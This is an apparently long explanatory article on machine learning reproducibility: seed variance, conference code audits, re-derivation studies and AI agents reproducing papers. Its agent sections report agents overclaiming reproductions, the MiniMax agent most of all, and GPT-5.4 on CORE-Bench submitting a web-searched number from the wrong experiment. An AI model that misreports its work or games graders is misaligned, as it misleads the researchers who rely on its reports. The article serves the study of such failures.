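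Rounding also affects training, where some common operations add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. A small change at the start can have large effects by the end. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite an experiment in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent led to substantial differences in the trained models' performance. Researchers can avoid much of this by fixing the seed and turning on settings that allow only operations with a fixed order. With such settings, LMSYS and its collaborators got identical curves from two training runs.

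### How much results vary between seeds

A fixed seed makes a result easier to repeat, but the result may still depend on that seed. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, changing only the seed within each experiment. Some models classified images and others forecast measurements such as temperatures or road traffic.

The table shows some of the results. A pass means that the model has gone through all the training data once.

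| Model and task | Length of training | Average over 100 seeds | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, classifying small images | 10 passes | 75.94% correct | 11.04 points |
| ResNet20, same task | 200 passes | 91.19% correct | 1.18 points |
| ViT-S-8, same task | 200 passes | 78.16% correct | 1.31 points |
| Autoformer, forecasting temperatures in electrical equipment | 1 pass | Error of 0.4593 | 0.0876 |
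| NLinear, same task | 9 passes | Error of 0.3922 | 0.0010 |

Over 100 runs, the gap between Autoformer's highest and lowest errors is about 19% of its average error, but for NLinear it is only about 0.3%. A tolerance that suits one model could therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. Two runs chosen at random would usually differ by less than these gaps, but a checker should still train with several seeds, if possible, to find out how much the result normally varies.

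An unlucky seed can also make a sound method look bad. The forecasting models averaged 2.8 unusually poor runs per 100, compared with 1.0 for image models trained from scratch. If a checker trains a forecasting model only once and gets a much worse result than the paper reports, that run may be one of the unusually poor ones.

The same kind of luck can determine which of two methods appears better. Coakley and Gundersen describe two programs for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When Reimers and Gurevych ran both with many seeds, the one with the lower published score tended to do better. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019), Bouthillier and colleagues warned that if researchers use a single seed to conclude which image classifier is best, "this conclusion will often be falsified if using a different seed."

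Rerunning the code with the authors' seed tests whether they got the number they published. Testing whether the method usually does that well requires retraining with new seeds, which is usually too expensive for large language models. The largest image model in Coakley and Gundersen's study had 86 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so their figures may not apply to much larger models.

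### Auditing the papers at a conference

Few papers ever get a full rerun, so it is hard to know how many would pass. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined the more basic question of whether the released code contains what a rerun would need. They used AuditOwl, an AI system that compares a paper's claims with its code, to check a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference.

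AuditOwl found code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. In most, the code was incomplete or differed from the paper's description. AuditOwl also tried to trace results back to the code that produced them, and succeeded for every result it tried in only 8% of the papers.

Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of these findings, which came from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. Most of the 609 discrepancies are therefore probably real. They checked only problems that AuditOwl had raised, so their check doesn't show how many it missed.

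The 8% figure excludes a paper if the code for even one result is missing or AuditOwl fails to find it, so many of the other papers may come with most of their code. The figure also doesn't mean that 8% of the papers passed a rerun, because finding the code for an experiment is different from repeating it. AuditOwl did run small tests to support about half of its findings.

At the STAI-X 2026 conference, Dong and colleagues had AI agents try to run papers' code, a skill that the benchmark CORE-Bench measures. For the 36 accepted papers, authors first filled in a checklist. For each table and figure, they gave the command to run, the expected output and running time, any tolerance, and whether the released files could reproduce all, part or none of the result. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result. A second agent reviewed the first agent's findings and decided whether the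 authors needed to explain or fix anything. Human reviewers had to approve every request before it was sent.

The papers contained 133 results, and the agents got new numbers or plots for 48 of them. The other 85 checks were unsuccessful, but in 68 of those the agents found no reason to request anything from the authors. Many experiments needed more time or computing power than the audit allowed, which limited the checks on about half of all the results. In other cases, the authors had already explained that their code was only a demonstration or covered only part of the data. The agents still recommended a request for three of the 48 results with new output, because that output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

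The reviewers sent 20 requests to the teams behind ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were about a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, but closing a request didn't always mean that the result had been reproduced. In six cases, the agent could not run the full experiment but recommended closing the request once it saw that the authors had supplied the missing code.

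The authors' checklists affected what the agents found. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents concluded that the authors needed to act in 58% of assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Some of the difference came from useful explanations in the completed checklists, but a checklist could also lead an agent to miss a real problem. One included an instruction to build a table from saved results, and all three agents that had it did so. An agent with a blank checklist went back to the original data and found that the code for generating it used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

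MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, also used an agent to check papers, and authors repaired or explained the problems it found. Dong and colleagues report that for some papers the agent examined the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. Logs can help establish where a number came from, but examining them does not test whether a new training run would produce the same result.

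### Why a failed run is not a refutation

If a program crashes or runs out of time, it produces no new result to compare with the paper. This leaves the paper's claim unverified but doesn't show that the claim is false. In Momeni and colleagues' study, nine of the 47 people failed to run the program they were given, even though the researchers had confirmed beforehand that every program ran from start to finish. One of the nine failed because the online environment ran out of memory.

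Checkers also make mistakes. At STAI-X, an agent reported that a calculation was missing from one paper's code, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the repository. Dong and colleagues also describe a project to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Its organisers had to withdraw a claim that one paper's result was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Reruns are evidence against a published number if the program finishes with the authors' settings and data but the results repeatedly fall outside the tolerance. The authors should then have a chance to explain the difference, since they may know of a setting or file that the checker missed. If they can't, readers have good reason to doubt the number. The method may still work, because the fault could be in the released code.

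## Re-deriving a result without the authors' code

If the released code may contain errors, a checker can ignore it and write a new program from the paper's description. When no code is public, this is the only option. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, examined papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025.

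Writing new code avoids the bugs in the old code. Suppose the authors' program trains on some of the test questions by mistake. A rerun would repeat the mistake and give the same inflated score. A checker who works from the paper, which doesn't mention the mistake, would train only on the training data and get a lower score. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), Edward Raff gives such bugs as one reason to avoid authors' code. He also argues that if nobody can get the result without the code, the paper may have failed to explain what made the method work.

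Re-derivation can still miss errors in anything the two teams share, such as the data. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) mentions a common benchmark for graph learning (machine learning on networks) that contained wrong values and affected six years of research. A new program tested on that benchmark would have used the same wrong values.

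### How one missing detail can decide the outcome

The checker has to guess whatever the description leaves out. For example, a paper may not fully describe the learning rate, which controls how far training moves a model's weights at each step.

Imagine a tiny model with a single weight, which has to learn the value of some quantity from noisy measurements. The true value is 100, the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the weight starts at 0. At each step, the program takes a new measurement and moves the weight part of the way towards it:

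new weight = old weight + learning rate × (measurement − old weight)

The paper reports a learning rate of 0.1, 3,000 steps and a typical error of 0.04, lower than a rival method's 0.10. It doesn't mention that the code cuts the learning rate to 0.001 after the first 1,000 steps.

| Learning rate | Typical (root mean squared) error after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout, as in the paper | 0.23 |
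| 0.001 throughout | 5.0 |
| 0.1 for 1,000 steps, then 0.001, as in the code | 0.04 |
| 0.003 throughout | 0.04 |

With a high learning rate, the weight gets close to 100 quickly but then keeps jumping towards each noisy measurement. With a low learning rate, the noise averages out, but the weight is still about 5 short of its target after 3,000 steps. The authors' program gets close quickly and also averages out the noise, but a checker who follows the paper gets an error of 0.23 and concludes that the new method performs worse than its rival.

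A checker who tries many learning rates might find that 0.003 gives the published error. The numbers would then match even if the checker had guessed wrongly about what the authors did.

Real models have many hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and training does not change. *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Pineau, 2018) surveyed 50 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Of these papers, 90% gave all the hyperparameters for the new method, but only 60% gave them all for the methods they compared it with, and 20% explained how the authors had chosen them. Some details are missing even from the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that authors sometimes raise a benchmark score by combining several models' predictions, but barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the released program.

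In *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018) reimplemented a model that judges how the meanings of two sentences are related. Their version got 86.38% of the test examples right, while the original paper reported 88.0%. As far as they could tell, the gap came mainly from the algorithm that updates the weights and the method for choosing which version of the trained model to test.

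### How often people have succeeded

In the largest study by a single person, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff (2019) reported his attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He excluded papers whose code he had looked at before succeeding and papers by people he knew well. A paper passed if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway on the numbers, so if a paper reported a 700-fold increase in speed, a 300-fold increase was close enough. Of the 255 papers, 162 (63.5%) passed.

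Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten were statistically significantly related to success. Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they specified their hyperparameters, had fewer equations per page or included more tables. With 26 features, one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the weaker results, such as the one for tables, need confirmation. Raff never reproduced a paper that required a computer cluster, although he had access to one. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference.

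Readability predicted Raff's success better than any other feature of the papers themselves, and he succeeded with every paper he rated "excellent". But he based the rating on how many times he had to read the paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, so it partly measures how easy the paper was to reproduce, which makes the finding weaker evidence about good writing.

McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* invited students and others to pick a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and test its experiments. Participants could use the authors' code if it was available, and could reproduce only part of the paper. The organisers asked them to report which parts they could reproduce and what resources this took, rather than give a simple pass or fail. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues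 (2020) say that participants took on 123 papers that year, and that most reports in these challenges are too detailed to reduce to a "reproducibility score".

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tries to count successes in a later challenge, covering the 44 reports submitted in 2022. Of these, 28 concerned papers with all their code and data available, and ten of those 28 papers were only partly reproducible by its standard. The standard was strict, and one report counted as unsuccessful because the best accuracy differed significantly from the original, even though the original hypothesis held.

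In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce 30 highly cited papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They thought the published material should be enough, so they did not contact the original authors. A paper counted as reproduced if all its experiments led to the original conclusions, and as partly reproduced if at least one did.

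| What the authors had shared | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team tried to re-derive the results of the 15 papers without usable code and at least partly succeeded for five (33%). For the other seven papers, the team used the authors' code, wrote any missing parts, and at least partly succeeded for six (86%). The sample is very small, and a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference.

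Data problems were the clearest sign that a reproduction would fail. In five papers, the dataset the team found online did not match the one described, and in four, the authors did not explain how they split the data into training and test sets. The team could not reproduce any of these papers, even partly. Missing hyperparameters mattered less than in Raff's study. Six papers left out hyperparameters, and the team still reproduced four of them at least partly.

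Raff's 63.5% and Gundersen and colleagues' 33% are not directly comparable. Raff chose papers that interested him, had no fixed time limit and could email the authors. Some of the papers described well-known algorithms, for which he could consult lecture notes. Gundersen and colleagues worked on a wider range of topics with less experience of each. They would also count a paper as partly reproduced if one of its ten experiments held up, while Raff would count it as a failure. The challenges differ further, because participants could choose their papers and use the authors' code.

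It is unclear whether Raff's figure is too high or too low. Raff considers it a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think it is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, because Raff worked on a narrow range of methods and got better with practice. Both biases may be real. The rates are also dated, since the papers in both studies are from 2017 or earlier and AI agents can now attempt much of this work.

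### What a failed re-derivation means

A failed attempt to reproduce a result may mean that the claim is false or that the attempt was flawed. Which is more likely depends partly on how often an attempt succeeds when the claim is true. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 published claims are true, and that a checker working alone succeeds with 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The checker will fail on 360 true claims and 95 false ones, so about 79% of the failures will involve true claims.

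Suppose that answers from the authors raise the success rate for true claims to 85% without changing the rate for false ones. The checker then fails on only 135 true claims and the same 95 false ones, so the share of failures that involve true claims drops to 59%. Two failures without the authors' help would lower it about as far, to 61%, but only if the attempts were independent. Attempts rarely are independent, because both checkers work from the same incomplete description.

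Raff's experience suggests that contact with authors matters a great deal. For 50 papers, he emailed the authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Part of the difference may have other causes. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors who were confident in their results may have been more willing to help, and note that large studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff adds that a reply may have made him try harder.

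Help from the authors can make a check less independent. If they supply a missing learning rate, the checker can publish it so readers can see what the paper left out. If they send their program, the check becomes partly a rerun. The checker should therefore report what the authors provided.

A second team may make better guesses or work for longer. Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, used dated records to work out how long 90 of his successful attempts had taken. The median was 53.5 days, but a few attempts took years and raised the average to 218.8 days. The longest attempt in his original study took four and a half years. These figures are calendar time, including periods when Raff was not working on the paper. Because success can take years, he treats a failed attempt as one that has not succeeded yet, much as a medical study treats a patient who is still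 alive when it ends. Gundersen and colleagues also ran out of time on 12 of their 22 papers.

If two teams get different results, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or a bad guess. If both get the same result and it contradicts the paper, a mistake by one team is a less likely explanation, and the paper may be wrong or may have left out something important.

Comparing intermediate quantities can show where the two programs diverge. In the learning-rate example, the checker could ask the authors for the typical error after every 500 steps. The two programs would agree up to step 1,000, with an error of about 0.23, and then diverge. This would suggest that the checker had the right data, starting value and update rule, and that the authors changed something at step 1,000. Most researchers already record logs of their experiments, including training curves, and Hicsonmez and colleagues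 propose that authors submit these with every paper.

The checker can also compare the number of examples in each part of the dataset with those reported in the paper, and try to reproduce the rival method's published score. If the scores match, the code for loading data and calculating scores is probably sound, and the problem is more likely to be in the implementation or description of the new method.

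Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he recalls unclear notation, missing steps and hyperparameters, and equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself. He rarely suspected that a result was false. After a single failure, with no word from the authors and no intermediate checks, a researcher can therefore say that the result has not been re-derived, but not that it is wrong. Pineau and colleagues observe that overturning a published finding may take several teams, even though publishing it took much less evidence.

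### Who does the work, and what they gain

Students have done much of this work. The organizers of the 2018 challenge encouraged lecturers to assign it as a final course project, and organizers of later challenges did the same. According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), students at the University of Amsterdam wrote nine of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020–21 challenge. They learned how to test a claim, and some of their reports raised well-supported doubts about the original results. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz et al., 2020) describes a website where people can register a reproduction even if they have checked only part of a paper.

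At first, few participants in reproducibility challenges got a publication from their work. *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) records that 90 teams took part and 26 submitted reports. The journal ReScience C published four of them. Some of the Amsterdam reports were later rejected because they offered no new insights, a difficult standard to meet when the task is to check an existing result.

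NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge would become an official track at the NeurIPS conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and they appear in TMLR's proceedings instead of the conference's. The organisers acknowledge that the field usually rewards novelty, and say that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* explicitly welcomes rigorous confirmations, so if reviewers follow it, researchers will no longer need a new discovery to get credit for a report.

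Readers of the original paper may still never see the report. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conference proceedings accept verification reports on papers they have already published. After peer review, a successful report would earn the original paper a visible badge with a link to the new code. There would be separate badges for results obtained with and without the authors' code. For the "without" badge, checkers would have to disclose any access to the original program, and asking an AI agent to translate that program would not count. If checkers found that a result did not hold, the authors could respond, and the journal would link the report to the paper once reviewers confirmed the problem.

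The badges would go only to complete verifications. This may be too demanding, since Gundersen and colleagues completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers they studied. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with a six-month pilot on five to ten papers, which would show how many people are willing to do the work on these terms.

One objection to re-deriving results is that researchers should spend the time on new work, because useful methods get tested anyway when other people try to build on them. Pineau and colleagues note that other teams reproduced the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release, despite the computing power required. They also argue that doing an experiment properly the first time is always more efficient than correcting it later.

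People who fail to build on a method often keep the failure to themselves, so the next group repeats it. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* (2019), Pineau recalls students at McGill who tried to improve another laboratory's model and could not get it to work. After reading papers and code and writing to the authors, they learned that getting close to the published results required "creative manipulations". A public report could have saved other groups the same search. Authors can benefit too. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported from a talk by Pineau that 80% of authors had changed their papers after feedback from the 2018 challenge.

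New work can also be less of an advance than it seems. Raff cites a study in which Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 algorithms for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and better-tuned versions of older methods could beat six of those. Checking existing results may advance such a field more than proposing another algorithm.

The objection is stronger for papers that nobody is likely to use. Few of them would be worth weeks of work, so checkers should usually start with results that many others rely on. López-Moreno and colleagues would allow each paper only one badge of each kind, partly to spread the effort over more papers. That would leave little reward for a second independent check of a very influential result, where an undetected error would do the most damage.

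## Using AI agents to reproduce published papers

AI agents could save researchers weeks of work on reruns and re-derivations by installing old libraries, repairing broken code and waiting for training runs. This would help most with the many papers that nobody would otherwise check. But somebody would still have to decide whether to believe an agent's report that a result did or did not hold.

### One reproduction from start to finish

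*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. One of the papers presents SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images with text. Before any agent started, the researchers chose 79.42% accuracy at classifying EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, as the result to reproduce, using a particular image model and 16 labelled examples per category. They also set the tolerance and a limit on computing time.

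For each paper, they picked the experiment that needed the least computing time while still supporting the main claim, since authors usually highlight their largest model or a whole set of benchmarks. They measured computing time in hours on an H100, an Nvidia GPU, and left out papers that would need more than 96 hours. For 80 of the 100 papers, they estimated the computing time because they could not take it directly from the text.

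The agent received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released, and the number it had to reach, but not the settings that produced that number. It had to find those in the paper, install the software, deal with errors and decide how to use its GPU hours. It then reported what it had run and measured, and assessed whether it had reproduced the result.

An agent that knows the published score can print it without running anything, so its report is weak evidence of a reproduction. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore graded the logs and output files. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it and checked that the agent had used the right data and settings. If the logs were inconclusive, it wrote its own program to recalculate the score from the saved outputs. It then gave a grade from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. A number copied from the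 paper or typed into the code received an automatic zero.

Claude did not repeat the experiments, so it could judge only the evidence each agent left. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 research areas, is stricter because it requires agents to submit work that graders can replay in a clean environment.

### How often the agents succeeded

Three of the agents used the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and the fourth used Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The best results depended heavily on what the papers' authors had released.

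| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Kind of check | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights (34 papers) | Run the code or test the released model | Rerun | 41% (DeepSeek) |
| Code and data (33 papers) | Train the model, then test it | Rerun | 27% (DeepSeek) |
| Data only (33 papers) | Write the method from its description | Re-derivation | 15% (Muse Spark) |

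DeepSeek succeeded with 14 papers in the first group, nine in the second and four in the third. Chance could explain the drop from the first group to the second, but not the drop from the first to the third. Having the code clearly helped, while the benefit of also having the weights is uncertain. The 15% success rate is far below Raff's 63.5%, but Raff accepted rough agreement and had no fixed time limit.

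Across all 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 reproductions, but Claude confirmed only 73. MiniMax claimed more successes than Claude confirmed (43 versus 10), while DeepSeek claimed fewer (19 versus 27).

Three people also graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing Claude's grades. Their verdicts matched Claude's with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the fraction of Claude's confirmed runs that the people also confirmed with the fraction of the people's confirmed runs that Claude also confirmed. If the people had confirmed 73 runs, as Claude did, a score of 0.82 would mean that both confirmed the same 60 runs and each confirmed 13 that the other didn't. Only one person graded each run, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

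Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they tested the new part against a published value before running the full experiment on GPUs. Successful runs were also more likely to use the authors' main script (58 of 73, compared with 160 of the 299 failures that the researchers could classify).

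In another 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. For seven papers, a setting in the files that came with the model also differed from the one in the text.

The attempts cost $4,835 in model use and GPU time, or $12.21 each. Because most of them failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66, not counting grading.

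These rates are weak evidence of how well the best available agents perform, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents to save money. They also ran each agent only once per paper. The models may have seen some of the papers' code during training, which would make the rates for papers with code too high.

### Why agents score near 100% on CORE-Bench

The best agents now solve nearly every task on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can run a paper's code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent solved all 39 tasks in the latest version and several others solved 38. Agents also did well on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other subjects, such as physics and engineering.

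CORE-Bench uses only code that someone has already confirmed will run. The agent gets the code, the data and a basic instruction file, and has to answer questions about the output, such as what accuracy the program reports. In RECLAIM, nobody knows beforehand whether the result can be reproduced. The agent also has to work out which settings produced the target number, and it may have to train a model or write missing code.

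The two studies also tested different agents. The CORE-Bench agents included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the gap between 41% and 100% may come from stronger models. The scaffold also made a large difference. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the CORE-Bench tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold but 51% with another. RECLAIM put all four models in the same very simple scaffold, so some might have done better in one designed for them.

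Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of successful agents on an earlier version of CORE-Bench and found errors in 15 of its 45 tasks, including wrong official answers, faulty grading and tasks that nobody could solve. Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file of saved results. These faults had been hard to spot when agents were weaker, because few got far enough to encounter them.

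Agents also tried shortcuts that did not work. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its data folder was empty because a link was broken. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If the number had been right, a grader that checked only the answer would have accepted the run as a reproduction.

The agents judged their own work poorly here too, but this time they were underconfident. In repeated runs of five agents, 93% of attempts succeeded, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

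Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment to see how much time an agent saves. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, five with GPT-5.4's help and five with no generative AI, and had up to three hours per paper.

Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long as working with one. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it. In the other six, people had to step in, and in one of those the agent had made a major error.

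The experiment measured only speed. Without independently confirmed answers, the researchers could not tell whether people working with the agent reached more correct conclusions. The participants were also few, experienced and involved in the study, so the time saved might differ for students or specialists in other fields.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

In July 2026 Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, began a public attempt to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) asked people to choose a paper, run a coding agent on it and publish a logbook of the experiments, simplifications and failures. The first 750 applicants could get $20 of GPU time, and Hugging Face offered another $4,000 in GPU credit as prizes. At the price Salunkhe and colleagues used, $20 buys ten hours on an H100.

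A language model judged the logbooks. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told it to distrust the agents' own conclusions and rechecked every claimed falsification themselves.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abubakar Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim passed in 51% of the papers, and every claim passed in 12% (266 papers). In 23%, at least one claim was judged false or contested. Many of the other checks were inconclusive because files were missing or the AI agents had run only small tests.

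The organisers' software extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. The 51% figure is generous because a paper with one confirmed claim and 15 untested ones counts towards it. The 23% figure is hard to interpret because one disputed side result is enough to put a paper in that group.

Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These conflicts are among the most useful outcomes for a reader because they show where a single agent's verdict would have been misleading. The challenge could detect them only because it had about three logbooks per paper.

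The checks uncovered real errors. One theorem about robustness was flawed. In another case, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only after a long time. One paper's code minimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. In another, the evaluation had been distorted by padding tokens, which are added to short texts so that a computer can process them alongside longer ones. Authors confirmed several of the problems and began correcting their papers.

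Human reviewers found that other claimed falsifications were wrong. Mistakes like the mix-up over units of running time that Dong and colleagues describe can produce such false claims. Abid concludes that people still need to look for mistaken assumptions, interpret behaviour over long periods and assess results that no single number captures.

### An audit of ICML's most selective papers

The challenge let participants choose their papers. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, instead used agents to examine all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks, about 0.7% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI's system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. Of the 168 papers, 104 had public code, and SAI completed reproductions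 of 105.

The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. Press accounts agree on these counts but divide them by different totals, which makes little difference to the conclusion. 机器之心 uses the 105 completed reproductions, which gives 32% and 7.6%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, uses the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which gives 37% and 8.7%.

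How SAI counted unfinished experiments matters more. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. The median was between 42% and 50% without the experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for, so much of the shortfall came from claims it had not properly tested. 程 overstates the result by describing 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, but also warns that a failed reproduction does not amount to fraud.

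Some problems are clear without rerunning the experiments. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but 6.31% of the released model's weights were trained, about eight times as many. Another paper reported a table of scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

Four papers relied on models that are no longer publicly available. Nobody outside the companies that own those models can repeat the experiments exactly, however good the code is. Another team could try the method on a newer model, but that would test a different claim.

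SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning everything in each of the 105 papers at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. In RECLAIM, each agent had to reproduce only one carefully chosen result, and the largest budget, 96 GPU hours, would cost $192. Cheap agents make the labour of checking affordable, but they don't reduce the computing time a large experiment needs.

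### Errors by automated graders

All these projects use a model to grade at least some of the work, and its reliability depends heavily on what material it is given. Models that read only a finished paper have a poor record. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one system whose own automated reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. For another system, the share of papers judged comparable to human work rose from 14% to 82% when a different model did the judging.

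In a benchmark called MLReplicate, an automated reviewer accepted ten of 45 papers written by AI systems. When people reviewed those ten, 59% of their reviews noted invented or unsupported claims. A polished paper can convince a reader who doesn't check the logs, and this seems to be at least as true of models as of people.

Graders that look for specific errors do better. 程 describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong equations, in published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. About 83% of its flags were correct, and it missed about 40% of the real errors. If those rates hold for a typical paper, it found about four real errors, raised one false alarm and missed two or three errors. The article's headline figure, that 99.2% of papers have a problem, includes any paper with at least one flag, even if that flag was a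 false alarm.

That checker dates from late 2025, and newer models miss far fewer errors, at least in economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in studies that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best model found 99% in a test where each case had a single error.

That figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a grader that flagged every sentence would also find all the errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the false-alarm rate separately, using an older model. It is also uncertain how far results from policy studies carry over to machine learning, where the error may be in a training script rather than in the paper.

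### When a person has to look

An agent's confirmation usually deserves more trust than its refutation. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. It confirms 40% of the true claims and wrongly refutes 3%, and it refutes 60% of the false claims and wrongly confirms 4%, leaving the rest without a verdict. The agent will confirm 380 true claims and two false ones, so a confirmation is almost always right. But it will refute 30 false claims and about 29 true ones, so nearly half of its refutations will be wrong.

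These invented numbers illustrate a real difference. A new run seldom matches the published number by accident, but a flawed run can easily miss it. A person should therefore check every refutation before anyone publishes it or accuses an author of an error. The organisers of the ICML challenge did this and found that some of the falsifications were wrong.

A researcher can check an agent's finding more easily if the agent shows exactly where the problem is. AuditOwl, the system Iversen and colleagues used to audit NeurIPS papers, points to specific lines in the code and specific passages in the paper, so a researcher can quickly see whether the code matches the paper. Checking that 6.31% of a model's weights are trained is similarly quick. Establishing that a method doesn't work as described takes much longer, because the researcher has to rule out mistakes in the agent's version.

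Confirmations can be wrong too, mainly when the agent copied the paper's number, took it from saved results, or changed the experiment until the number matched. A grader with access to the logs can catch much of this. People should still check a random sample of confirmations to estimate how often the grader accepts a false one, and they should check every confirmation that an important decision depends on.

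When several agents try to reproduce the same paper, their disagreements help show what a person should investigate first. Agreement between agents that use the same model is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way or draw on the same code from their training data. A second attempt adds more evidence if it uses a different company's model, and more still if one agent runs the original code while the other works only from the paper.

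A person also has to judge whether the agent tested what the authors meant. For each paper, RECLAIM chose the single experiment that would support the central claim, and checked the choices by hand. An agent that picks its own target may confirm an easy side result and leave the main claim untested. A report on an automated reproduction should therefore name the experiment and its scale along with the verdict.

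## Measuring a model's benchmark score again

Remeasuring a finished model's score is usually cheaper than reproducing a paper. Outsiders can do it even with a closed model, as long as the company sells access. If their score differs from the published one, they have to work out whether the model or the test conditions caused the difference.

### From a question to a headline score

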